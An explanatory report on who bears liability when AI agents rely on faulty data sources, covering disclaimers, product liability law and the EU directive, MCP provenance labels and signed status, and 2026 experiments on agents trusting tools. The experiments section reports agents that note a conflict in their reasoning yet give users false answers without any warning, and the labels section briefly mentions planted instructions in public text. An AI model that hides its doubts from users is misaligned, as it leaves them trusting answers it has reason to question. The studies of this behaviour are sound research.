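Together, these disclaimers leave the customer with the whole loss, but they may not all be enforceable. Each applies only between one party and the people who accepted its terms, and a court can ask who made the mistake. Just as a people-search company can't choose its own legal status, Tradier can't settle who caused an error by naming the AI as the author. However, a customer who lost $500 is unlikely to sue two companies to challenge their disclaimers.

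Large banks are taking a similar position on agents that act in customers' accounts. JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026) reports that the bank is also blocking outside agents from logging in. Other major US banks have told customers they could be financially responsible for an agent's mistakes, according to Michelle's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

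### When is information a product?

Negligence claims fail if everyone took reasonable care, but under product liability law the maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless. Product liability mostly covers injury and damaged property, so it would not cover the £4,000. It could matter a great deal to the pharmacy's customer if the assistant wrongly said that aspirin was safe with warfarin and the customer suffered a serious bleed.

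A customer suing under product liability law would have to show that a product was at fault. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, since strict liability for ideas could deter people from publishing them. It also held that the publisher had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy.

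The readers had pointed to earlier cases in which courts treated aeronautical charts as products. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same court had treated an approach chart as a defective product after an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the route from above and from the side at different scales, which could mislead a pilot who assumed they matched. In *Winter*, the court explained that such charts are technical tools, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a book about how to use a compass. It added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also count as a product.

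*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) bears most directly on wrappers. Jeppesen had turned the text of a US government landing procedure into a chart. The procedure was faulty, and an aircraft crashed in Alaska. Jeppesen argued that it had only republished official information, but the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict against it because the chart was Jeppesen's own product, wherever the data came from. The same reasoning could be used against a company that sells a drug-interaction tool built on FDA's labels.

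An AI agent is partly like a reference book and partly like an instrument. Its explanation of how anticoagulants work resembles a passage in an encyclopedia, but if it takes two drug names and returns "safe" or "unsafe", a user will treat it as an instrument. A federal judge in Florida drew a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide. The judge let the product claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, but not so far as they concerned the ideas it expressed. This early ruling on whether the claims could go ahead leaves open whether a wrong drug answer would count as a defect or as an expressed idea.

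### The EU's new rules

The European Parliament and Council answered part of this question in *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024), which replaces a law from 1985. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. But it does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the contents of an e-book, a result much like the one in *Winter*.

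Suppose a pharmacy chain in Germany launches an assistant under its own name in January 2027, and it gives a customer the wrong answer about aspirin and warfarin. The claim could run as follows:

1. *Who is the manufacturer?* The company that developed the assistant is one. The chain is another if it has put its own brand on the assistant, since that presents the chain as the maker.
2. *Is the drug data part of the product?* The directive covers a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The directive's example is the supply of live traffic data to a navigation system. A drug database that the assistant needs for checking interactions looks similar.
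3. *Did the manufacturer control that service?* It did if it built the connection in, or authorised someone else to supply it. Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, is not enough.
4. *Was the product defective?* The test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If a product's very purpose is to prevent harm, as with an interaction checker, its failure to do so counts towards a defect.
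5. *Can the customer prove it?* The customer must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court can order the companies to disclose evidence, such as logs, and must presume a defect if they refuse. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

Built-in sources differ from user-added ones in who controls them. If the chain builds an openFDA wrapper into its assistant, the chain and the developer may be liable for the wrapper's errors. If a user connects the same wrapper to a general-purpose agent, the agent's developer has a good argument that it only allowed the connection. A developer that lists the wrapper in its own directory of approved tools would be somewhere in between, and courts will have to decide how much approval amounts to consent.

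The directive excludes information but includes data services, which creates some tension. A wrong sentence may be mere information in a downloaded drug label but a component defect in a live feed. The directive's traffic example suggests that a feed can count as a component, but a publisher could argue that its service worked properly and only the content was wrong. No court has settled this yet, and it matters a great deal for agents because most of their sources deliver content through a service.

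The directive is clearer about free wrappers. It excludes open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects in place of the person who wrote it. The companies in the chain therefore could not redirect a customer's claim to the hobbyist who wrote the wrapper.

A disclaimer can't take away the customer's rights, because the directive bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person. Warnings don't make a defective product safe either. If the chain repeated openFDA's advice not to rely on the data for medical decisions in every answer, it would still be liable for a defect in a tool it offers for those decisions. But a court could reduce the compensation if the assistant specifically told the customer to ask a pharmacist before taking the two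 drugs together and the customer carelessly ignored the warning.

The directive protects people, not companies, and only against certain losses:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Hospital costs and lost wages after a bleed | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor has certified | Yes |
| Family photos that an agent destroys | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| Business records that an agent destroys | No |
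| An exit charge paid because of a wrong figure | No, because it is purely financial |
| A leak of personal data, with no other harm | No, though data protection law may apply |

So an EU client in the position of the English one would have to rely on national rules about contracts and negligence. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier to prove when AI was involved, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that EU lawmakers are now split over whether to bring AI liability rules back.

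#### Which countries are ready

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass the national laws needed to carry out the directive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from that summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

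Germany has since modernised its product liability law. Parliament scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). The Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

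When an EU country is late in writing a directive into national law, a private person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company. An Austrian patient might have to sue under the old national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows, or claim compensation from the state for the delay.

National laws will also differ in some details. The directive lets manufacturers escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to deny them this defence. That could matter for AI systems, whose developers may argue that no known test would have exposed a particular failure.

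The new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An assistant launched in 2025 stays under the old law unless an update changes it so substantially that it counts as a new product. The EU originally set the cut-off at 9 December, then corrected it. The summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) gives the original date, so an agent that relied on that official summary would wrongly exclude a product launched on 9 December 2026.

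### Does an agent accept a source's terms?

Many publishers put their disclaimers in a contract that anyone who uses the data supposedly accepts. This raises the question of whether an agent can accept such a contract on someone's behalf.

In most of the United States, an AI agent can form a contract that binds whoever uses it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognises contracts formed by "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed what they did. The law treats these programs as tools, so they have no obligations of their own. The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) takes a similar approach for countries that choose to adopt it. It includes an optional rule that a party can't take advantage of an automated action if it should have known that the other side could not reasonably have expected that action.

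A contract requires notice of the terms and some sign of agreement. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio ran a program that queried Register.com's database of domain-name owners every day, and used their contact details for marketing. Register.com sent its terms, which forbade mass marketing, with each reply, so Verio saw them only after it had the data. The Second Circuit accepted that a single query might not have bound Verio, but held that once Verio knew the terms, it couldn't keep taking the data every day while rejecting them.

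openFDA's replies work in much the same way, with a link to the terms in "meta". An agent that calls a source once and finds such a link afterwards has probably not bound anyone. A firm whose agent calls the source every morning is closer to Verio.

People at Verio admitted knowing the terms, while an agent may be the only one to have read them. Courts usually treat what a human agent knows as known to the employer, but it's uncertain whether they would extend this to software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at around 250 times the market rate, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had known, because the programs only followed the programmer's instructions. That approach is hard to apply to an agent that picks its own sources and reads notices its developer has never seen. A firm that stores the notices in its logs would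 at least struggle to argue that it had no chance to read them.

Who counts as the user also depends on how the deployer set up the connection. If the wrapper's author registered with the publisher and all calls use the author's access key, the author accepted the publisher's terms, but the advice firm may not have. If the firm registered, the terms bind it. The firm's client is bound in neither case, because the client only received advice. The publisher's protection against the client therefore comes from negligence law, where a notice can be effective without anyone agreeing to it.

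Some companies avoid the uncertainty by getting consent from a person before the agent makes any calls. When a customer enables Tradier's server, Tradier treats that as authorisation to send account data to the AI provider. CrossTrade's *AI Trading Agents Disclaimer*, which covers trading software, goes further by requiring anyone who connects an AI client to accept full responsibility for how the AI provider handles their data.

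An agent that clicks "I accept" during a task could bind its user not only to a disclaimer but also to terms such as fees, arbitration or a promise to cover the publisher's legal costs. It should stop and ask first unless the user or deployer has authorised it to accept such terms.

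## Recording a source's status in data an agent can read

An agent can stop before accepting a source's terms, or reject an index that a regulator has issued a notice against, only if it learns of the terms or the notice in time. Both may be on a web page the agent never opens. Provenance metadata, meaning machine-readable information about where data came from, when, and under what status and terms, would deliver these facts with the data. MCP can carry such metadata but has no standard fields for most of it.

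### What MCP carries now

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. If a hint is missing, the application should assume the riskier answer.

| Hint | What it covers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite things | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | No |
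| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties, such as websites | Yes |

An openFDA wrapper without hints is therefore treated as a tool that might delete data. None of the four hints covers regulatory status. `openWorldHint` comes closest, but it would probably be `true` for both a drug-label service and a search of health forums.

The hints may also be untrustworthy. When developers first discussed them, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked how a client (the part of the application that talks to servers) could use a flag it couldn't trust. According to a blog post by the MCP maintainers, the developers compromised by calling all the flags hints and requiring clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. The maintainers add that many servers provide no hints and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. A hint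 for "authorised by a regulator" would be even less trustworthy, because an unauthorised provider would gain from setting it.

The July 2026 version of the protocol added no new hints, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Two of its additions help little with recording a source's status. Servers should now identify themselves in every reply, but according to the Model Context Protocol schema, this identity is self-reported and clients should not rely on it for security decisions. Servers must also state how long a client may reuse a list of tools, but a wrapper could declare its tool list fresh for an hour while serving drug labels that are a year out of date. An older optional field, `lastModified`, can give the date of a piece of content.

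For anything else, developers can use `_meta`, a free-form field on tools, calls and replies that is separate from the "meta" part of openFDA's own replies. A developer picks a key based on a domain name, such as `com.example/my-field`, and puts any data under it. The maintainers suggest `_meta` for information that matters only when one organisation runs both the server and the client. A bank could record regulatory status in `_meta` today, but only agents whose software it has written to look for that key would read it.

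### Labels that travel with the data

SEP-1913, a draft proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels to the data that tools return. Morrow's summary, in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* (2025), lists labels for sensitive data, private data, data from the open world and signs of malicious activity, as well as an attribution field for where the data came from. A server could label each item in a list of search results separately.

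The proposal described in Model Context Protocol (2026) carries labels forward as an agent combines data. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a yes-or-no label stays on once any input has it, and each new source is added to the attribution. If the pharmacy's agent read a customer's list of medicines and then a drug label, its combined notes would count as private and name both sources, and the application could refuse to send them to a web search tool.

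Attribution would help an agent remember which source supplied which fact, but naming a source does not establish its status. Status would also need different rules for carrying it forward:

- *Use restrictions* should persist. A summary of a people-search profile is still off limits for choosing a tenant.
- *Places* should narrow. If one source's data licence covers France and Germany and another's covers Germany and Austria, the agent may show a table that combines them only in Germany.
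- *Authorisation* should not carry over at all. If an agent averages a registered agency's credit rating with its own estimate, the result is not a registered agency's rating.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed the proposal SEP-1913 as a draft in April 2026, and in late November the protocol's index did not list it as accepted or final. The protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a proposal to have a sponsoring working group, a working prototype and the core maintainers' approval. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, the developer kapil8811 submitted trial software that includes a clinic's server with eight labelled tools. The labels can mark data as covered by HIPAA, a US law that protects the privacy of patients' health data, but that marking does not indicate whether the publisher has permission to operate.

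Microsoft and GitHub already use similar labels in `_meta`. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains that GitHub's MCP server can mark content from public code repositories as "untrusted" and content from private ones as "trusted". The client combines the labels as the agent works, and before a tool call a set of rules can allow the call, block it or refer it to a person. This defends against outsiders who plant instructions for an agent in public text. The labels don't indicate accuracy, so a wrong dose in a hospital's private files would be "trusted" and the correct dose on a public website would not.

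### What would a client do differently?

The maintainers test each proposed hint by asking what a client would do differently because of it. `readOnlyHint` passes because a client can use it to skip a confirmation step. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, asked this question about an early draft of another proposal.

A status label should give the client a specific reason to act. "ESMA has issued a notice against this benchmark" does, because a bank's agent can refuse to put the benchmark into a new loan. So do "not for screening tenants" and "prices delayed by 20 minutes". A label that just read "regulated" would be too vague, because the client wouldn't know what the provider had permission to do, or where. "Has a disclaimer" wouldn't help either, since nearly every source has one.

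The maintainers also ask whether a hint needs trust to be useful. For a source's status, the answer depends partly on who benefits from the label. A provider has little reason to invent a 20-minute delay, so an agent can act on that notice even if it knows nothing about the provider. An agent should require better evidence for a claim of authorisation, because the provider has a lot to gain from making one.

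### Terms in an agent's instructions

Some developers put a source's terms in the agent's instructions instead. Google DeepMind's GitHub repository `science-skills` includes a skill for openFDA. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. Remote OpenClaw's *openFDA Search and Query*, a copy of the openFDA skill, tells the agent to look for a file named `LICENSE_NOTIFICATION.txt` before it starts. If the file is missing, the agent must "prominently notify the user" to check openFDA's terms and licence, then create the file with the notice's text and the time. On later runs the agent finds the file and skips the notice. Google DeepMind's *pubchem-database* (2026), a skill for a chemistry database, has the same step.

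This passes the maintainers' test because the agent does something definite. It also leaves a record that could matter in a dispute over whether the user had notice of the terms. But the user gets a link rather than an explanation, and a second person who shares the folder may get nothing. One notice per folder is reasonable for licence terms, which are the same for every query, but it would do little for the pharmacy's customer, who needs to know about the specific passage on warfarin and aspirin.

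API3 runs a third-party openFDA wrapper that sends openFDA's disclaimer, terms, licence and update date with every response. API3 also states that FDA does not endorse it or the wrapper. An agent that calls the wrapper thousands of times will receive the same boilerplate each time, but it will also receive the update date, which other wrappers drop.

### Who vouches for the status?

If a tool's reply describes its provider as an "authorised payment institution", that may only be the provider's claim about itself, which any provider could make. Alternatively, someone else may have checked the provider and signed a statement, and an agent can verify the signature with the signer's public key. The agent can also look the provider up in the regulator's register, which gives the most direct evidence of current status, provided that the agent finds the right register and entry.

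#### Signed status in European payments

Europe has used signed status for years in open banking, where a customer lets another company's app read their bank account or make payments from it. Under an EU law known as PSD2, the bank has to know that the company is authorised. The company shows this with a digital certificate, whose format is the subject of ETSI's *Certificate Profiles and TSP Policy Requirements for Open Banking* (2026), a European technical standard. It works roughly like this:

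1. A national regulator authorises the company and enters it in a public register.
2. The company applies to an approved certificate issuer. The issuer confirms the company's licence and roles first, according to DigiCert, which issues such certificates.
3. The issuer signs a certificate that contains the company's authorisation number, its roles and the name of its regulator.
4. The company presents the certificate when it connects to the bank. It can also use one type of certificate to seal data, so that others can later verify who sent them.
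5. The bank checks the issuer's signature, checks that the issuer has not revoked the certificate, and compares the roles with the request.

Here the bank holds the data and checks the caller. An agent could use the same method to check a source.

The roles make the certificate much more useful than a "regulated" label. `PSP_AI` covers reading account information and `PSP_PI` covers starting payments, so a bank can let a company with only the `PSP_AI` role see a balance but refuse its payment order. The European Payments Council points out that a company can ask for a certificate with `PSP_AI` alone, so that a thief could not use it to start payments.

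However, a certificate can stay active after its holder loses authorisation. Konsentus' *Are eIDAS certificates sufficient for PSD2 Open Banking?* describes market participants' worries that banks would share data with such companies. The European Banking Authority (EBA) responded that regulators may ask issuers to revoke certificates in such cases. But regulators have to send the request, and the EBA's *List of email addresses of the national competent authorities* (2022) gave no address for the regulators of Cyprus, the Czech Republic or Denmark. Checking only the register is not enough either because, as Retail Banker International noted, it has no information on certificates. A careful bank therefore identifies the caller from its certificate, then checks the register to see whether it is still authorised.

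One issuer told the EBA that it and a national regulator had found two interpretations of which register the authorisation number in a certificate should come from. Software that checks the certificate against the wrong register could reject a properly authorised company.

#### Looking up a register

Official registers list many of the people, firms and products an agent might need to check, but an entry often proves less than it seems to.

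| Register | What an entry shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| UK Financial Services Register | Which regulated activities a firm may carry on | Permission for other activities |
| US registry of health provider numbers | The number that identifies a clinician, mainly for billing | A current licence, which comes from a state board |
| A US state's list of lawyers | Whether a lawyer may practise in that state | Permission to practise in another state |
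| FDA's list of device makers | That a company has registered and listed its devices | That FDA has cleared or approved them |

In the UK, a doctor can be on the General Medical Council's register without holding a licence to practise. Medical device registration is likewise separate from clearance and approval, so an agent has to choose the right dataset. The Google DeepMind skill lists a separate openFDA search for each. If a user asks whether FDA has cleared a blood glucose meter, an agent that searched only the registrations could find the maker and wrongly answer yes.

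Names are the most common difficulty. According to the same skill, a loose search in openFDA returns "noisy partial matches", while an exact search can return nothing because the database lists names such as "TYLENOL Extra Strength". Searches for people and firms have similar problems, since two doctors in one state may share a name and a firm may trade under a name other than its registered one. Fraudsters also copy the names and registration numbers of real financial firms, so even a matching number can mislead. An agent should check the number and at least one other detail, such as the web address or phone number, against the register.

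A loose match is usually more dangerous than a failed one, because it attributes someone else's licence to an unlicensed person. A failed match could still harm an honest provider if the agent reported the provider as "unlicensed". The agent can accurately say "I found no entry under this name in the state's register", which lets the user supply a licence number or another spelling. If several entries fit, the agent should ask which one the user means rather than take the top result.

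Entries can also be out of date, and so can an agent's stored copy of them. The agent should keep the date of each lookup with the result. Yesterday's lookup may be too old for a bank that is about to sign a loan.

### What a signature proves

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that a valid signature on a tool proves who published the code, not what the code does. Signed data have a similar limit. API3 signs every response from its openFDA wrapper, so a user can confirm that API3's server sent the text and that nobody has changed it since. But FDA did not sign anything, so the user still has to trust API3's claim that the text came from FDA.

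Content credentials apply the same idea to files. Under C2PA, an open standard that many media and technology companies support, a publisher can sign a record of who made an image, video or document and how they edited it, and attach that record to the file. Software can then detect later changes. Valid credentials don't show that the content is correct, because a publisher could type the wrong exit charge into a table and then sign it. Many websites remove the record when people upload a file, so a missing credential is weak evidence of tampering.

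Signatures can also control which servers an agent uses. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, describes a system in which a server publishes a short signed statement at a fixed web address. The statement gives the level of sensitive data, such as patient records, that the server may handle. Before the agent makes any call, its host software runs several checks:

- The signer is on the host's own list of trusted signers, and the signer's key has not expired.
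- The host's list allows this signer to vouch for the level in the statement.
- The signature is valid.
- The level is high enough for the data that the agent wants to send.
- The statement covers this server's address, if it names any.

The host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server, so a server used for reading email can't offer the agent a tool for deleting the mailbox. Metere acknowledges that none of this stops an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools, and the system can't yet revoke an individual statement. The system is still a good model for regulatory status, particularly because it limits what each signer may vouch for. An agent could accept a financial regulator's signature on a firm's authorisation but reject that regulator's signature on a drug's approval.

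Some processors can sign a statement of exactly which code is running in a protected part of the chip. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) presents a gateway that uses such statements to let outsiders verify which tools an agent called and which rules the gateway applied. This verification doesn't prove that the rules were the right ones. Siddique also notes that researchers with physical access to a machine have extracted the signing keys using equipment that cost under $1,000. The gateway does not yet cover the tool server's reply, so it could confirm that an agent asked for warfarin's label but not that the right label came back.

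### A status record for one source

A short record can combine these kinds of evidence. Suppose a bank in Paris has an agent that helps staff research companies. One of its tools returns ESG ratings from an invented provider, Example Ratings. The bank's own software sits between the agent and the provider, and adds this record to the `_meta` field of each reply:

```
"com.example.bank/source-status": {
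  "publisher":      "Example Ratings Ltd, Dublin",
  "status":         "application pending with ESMA; not yet authorised",
  "register_entry": (link to the provider's entry in ESMA's register),
  "checked":        "2026-12-04",
  "place":          "licensed for display in the EU only",
  "permitted_use":  "internal research; no redistribution",
  "data_date":      "2026-09-30",
  "warnings":       ["emissions of shipping companies are estimates"]
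}
```

An analyst asks the agent how a shipping company's climate record compares with its competitors'. Each field changes what the agent does:

| Field | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Publisher | Names Example Ratings in the answer, not the wrapper or ESMA |
| Status | Uses the rating, because existing providers may operate while ESMA considers their applications, but doesn't call the provider authorised |
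| Register entry and date checked | Looks the entry up again if the answer depends on the provider's status and the last check is too old |
| Place | Doesn't show the rating to a colleague in London until someone at the bank has checked the contract |
| Permitted use | Puts the rating in an internal note but leaves it out of a brochure for clients |
| Data date | Gives the date and looks for anything important that the company has published since September |
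| Warnings | Tells the analyst that the emissions are estimates, which it could leave out for a question about a retailer |

The record has no field for the provider's general disclaimer, because the agent would do nothing with it. The bank can keep the full text in its logs in case of a dispute.

The bank compiles the record itself because it can check the register and has read its contract. Example Ratings could supply the data date and the warning, but the bank should check the company's description of its authorisation against the register before copying it. Microsoft has published gateway software that adds security labels for servers that don't send any, and a similar gateway could add status records. Someone would have to keep the records current, which is probably manageable for a bank with 30 sources and much harder for a general-purpose agent that might call any server on the internet.

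Some status fields will be empty. *APPA* (2026) sensibly treats a missing security label as unknown rather than as somewhere between trusted and suspicious. If a task depends on the missing status, the agent should look the provider up. When the analyst only wants last year's emissions in tonnes, which the EU's rules on ESG ratings do not cover, the agent can leave the field empty and check the figure against the company's annual report.

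The bank also has to decide which fields to leave to the model's judgement. A model can judge whether a warning about shipping companies is relevant, but it might fail to apply a ban on redistribution halfway through a long task. The bank's software can enforce the ban by blocking any email that would send the rating to a client. Microsoft's rules can also fetch information before they allow a call, such as the list of people who would see a message. A bank could use the same method to query ESMA's register before each call, so that the agent never relies on an old copy.

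## How agents respond to source labels and warnings in experiments

If a bank leaves a warning to its model's judgement, it is assuming that the model will act on what it reads. Researchers published several experiments in 2026 that bear on this assumption. They varied different things:

- *The content of a tool's reply.* Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, replaced correct replies with false ones. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave agents a prediction tool that was often wrong and compared models of different sizes.
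- *The name of the source.* Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different names to the same content. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, had invented government agencies, newspapers and people contradict each other. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied agents that searched real websites, then swapped the websites' names.
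- *The appearance of rigour.* Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave one source valid statistics, impossible ones or none.
- *A label.* Yang and colleagues also attached reliability labels to false search results. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, marked a record as unchecked. Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacySkills*, labelled sources by how far they intruded on a user's privacy.
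- *Access to the full source.* Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, measured how far agents overstate their sources and whether giving them the whole documents helps.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies a source's licence, regulatory status or disclaimer and measures what an agent does, so the evidence on regulatory labels is indirect. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) examines whether models can identify articles that journals have withdrawn. Retraction is also a formal status, but the paper tests what models learned in training, whereas an agent would usually receive a regulatory label in a tool's reply.

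### When a tool returns something false

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models on three tasks: answering factual questions with web search, summarising documents with a sub-agent (a second AI model that reads a document and reports back), and doing arithmetic with a code executor, which runs programs the model writes. The researchers took correct replies from these tools and changed only the part that mattered for the answer. A model that searched for Germany's chancellor, for example, might receive ordinary-looking results naming a former chancellor, Olaf Scholz.

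They then measured how often the false content reached the user. The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which an agent repeats a tool's false content in its final answer. The *override rate* is the adoption rate among items the model gets right without a tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 35.5% | 33.5% |

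A high adoption rate can be reasonable, because search tools supply facts that a model lacks. A model whose training ended before an election, for example, should usually accept search results about who won. Adoption was higher for facts that change quickly. The override rate is harder to justify. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that no recent event could change, but several named Albert II after reading false search results.

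Agents were most likely to adopt plausible errors. They adopted an invented name or an implausible number or date 36.9% of the time. When the false search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, they adopted it 12.6% of the time on average. The wrong exit charge that cost the adviser's client £4,000 would count as a plausible error, since many funds charge nothing on exit.

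Delegation could worsen the problem. When agents answered questions about a long document that a sub-agent had read for them, they adopted 94.7% of the false claims in the sub-agent's reports. In another test, six models had to look up a fact with one tool and then use it in a calculation with another. Their accuracy was above 98% when both tools were right and about 20% to 26% when both were wrong.

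Yang and colleagues also gave a subset of the search questions to four models they class as frontier, or among the most advanced: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These did somewhat better than the average of the 14 but still adopted roughly half of the false answers. Their override rates were between 33.3% and 40.0%.

How the information arrived also mattered, at least for arithmetic. Six models repeated false results in 40.2% of cases when the results came from the code executor, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same results. For web search, the two figures were almost the same, 75.4% and 77.4%. The arithmetic comparison is imperfect because an agent with a tool also works through more steps. Even so, a developer who tests a warning by pasting it into a chat may learn little about how the agent will respond when a tool returns the same warning.

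Wang and Vemuri found even more deference in a narrower task. Their agent sorted research papers by subject, using a tool that predicted each paper's subject from its citation links to other papers. A separate call to the tool returned a score meant to flag predictions that were probably wrong. With the largest model, the agent's answers matched the tool's predictions 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, though those predictions were right for only 30% to 71% of papers, depending on the group. The agent could make six calls per paper, but in 83% of cases it made only one and never looked at the score.

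The models were small and had instructions to consult the tools, so stronger agents might be more likely to look for notices. But an agent also has to look for many real notices, such as Microsoft's table of price delays.

### Doubts that never reach the user

In the search and arithmetic tasks, Yang and colleagues found that agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content. Most of these warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of the searches where it adopted a false answer. Without that model, the rate was 1.5%.

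There is evidence that the other models noticed something was wrong. Agents often made more tool calls when the replies were false, especially in arithmetic. The researchers also read the reasoning of six models. When two Qwen models adopted a false arithmetic result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of cases, and it contained the correct value in well over half. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of the available summaries of its search reasoning, but it did not warn the user in any of the corresponding answers.

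Two GPT models mentioned conflicts much less often, in 4% to 15% of cases. That may be because OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, or because the two models noticed fewer conflicts.

An agent answering the pharmacy's customer could therefore read openFDA's disclaimer, note in its reasoning that the text may differ from the approved label, and then answer as if the disclaimer weren't there. A deployer who finds that note in the logs can't assume that the agent told the customer.

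Passing the warning on may not be enough either. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people read paragraphs on health, finance and AI-generated information that carried disclaimers. They generally still rated the paragraphs as credible and said the disclaimers had influenced them only moderately. A bold disclaimer at the end had the most influence on average, but the differences between positions could have been due to chance. People also trusted the health paragraphs more than the others, which may make a warning about drug data less effective.

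### What labels changed

Yang and colleagues labeled false search results with either a reliability rating or the name of a source, and told six models to consider the labels when choosing information.

| Label on the false result | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| "Low" reliability | 70.3% |
| "High" reliability | 74.9% |
| Reliability score of 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability score of 0.95 | 73.7% |
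| Reuters | 72.2% |
| X | 71.1% |

The "Low" label worked best. All six models repeated fewer false answers when they saw it, but they still repeated seven in ten. It made little difference whether a result appeared to come from Reuters, a news agency, or from X, a social network.

Part of the 5.1-point drop from the unlabelled test may come from the instruction to consider labels, which the models in that test did not receive. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, adopted fewer false answers even when the label was "High" (74.6%, against 81.4% with no label). The difference between "Low" and "High", which isolates the effect of the label itself, was 4.6 points. Since every labelled result was false, the test does not show whether "Low" would also have led the models to reject correct answers.

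Bronder tested both correct and false records in a much smaller experiment with one model, Claude Opus 5. In each conversation, the model was asked for the colour code of an invented item, and it could answer or abstain after a tool returned a record with a code. Some records had ten extra fields, including a status of "unchecked" and two cautionary notices, which makes this the closest published test of something like a disclaimer.

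| Record | Followed when false | Followed when correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 | 11 of 36 |
| Marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 | 18 of 36 |

The model followed 25 of 36 unmarked records and 18 of 36 records marked with a notice, so the notices may have made it more cautious in general. These totals combine false and correct records because the model had no means of telling them apart. The notices made the model less likely to follow correct records and did not reduce how often it followed false ones, but that difference must come from chance or from quirks of the particular codes.

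Even that is uncertain because there were so few trials, and Bronder presents it as exploratory. Four days later, the model followed only 7 of 24 false unmarked records, half as many as before. The pattern is still what one would expect from boilerplate, because true and false records carried the same notices.

Biéchy and colleagues found a larger effect from labels. Their study comes closest to testing a use restriction because the source to avoid was as accurate as the others. In one task, an agent booking a ride from an airport needed to know the arrival terminal. It could ask the user, check a public flight tracker or open the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details. All three gave the same terminal. Across 55 such tasks, five models opened the confidential source in 30% of runs, though they never needed to.

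The researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source that was sufficient. The other was a label beside each source's description: "minimal" for asking the user, "low" for public sources and "extreme" for confidential ones.

- The instruction alone reduced use of confidential sources from 30% to 29%.
- The labels alone reduced it to 23%.
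- The two together reduced it to 15%.

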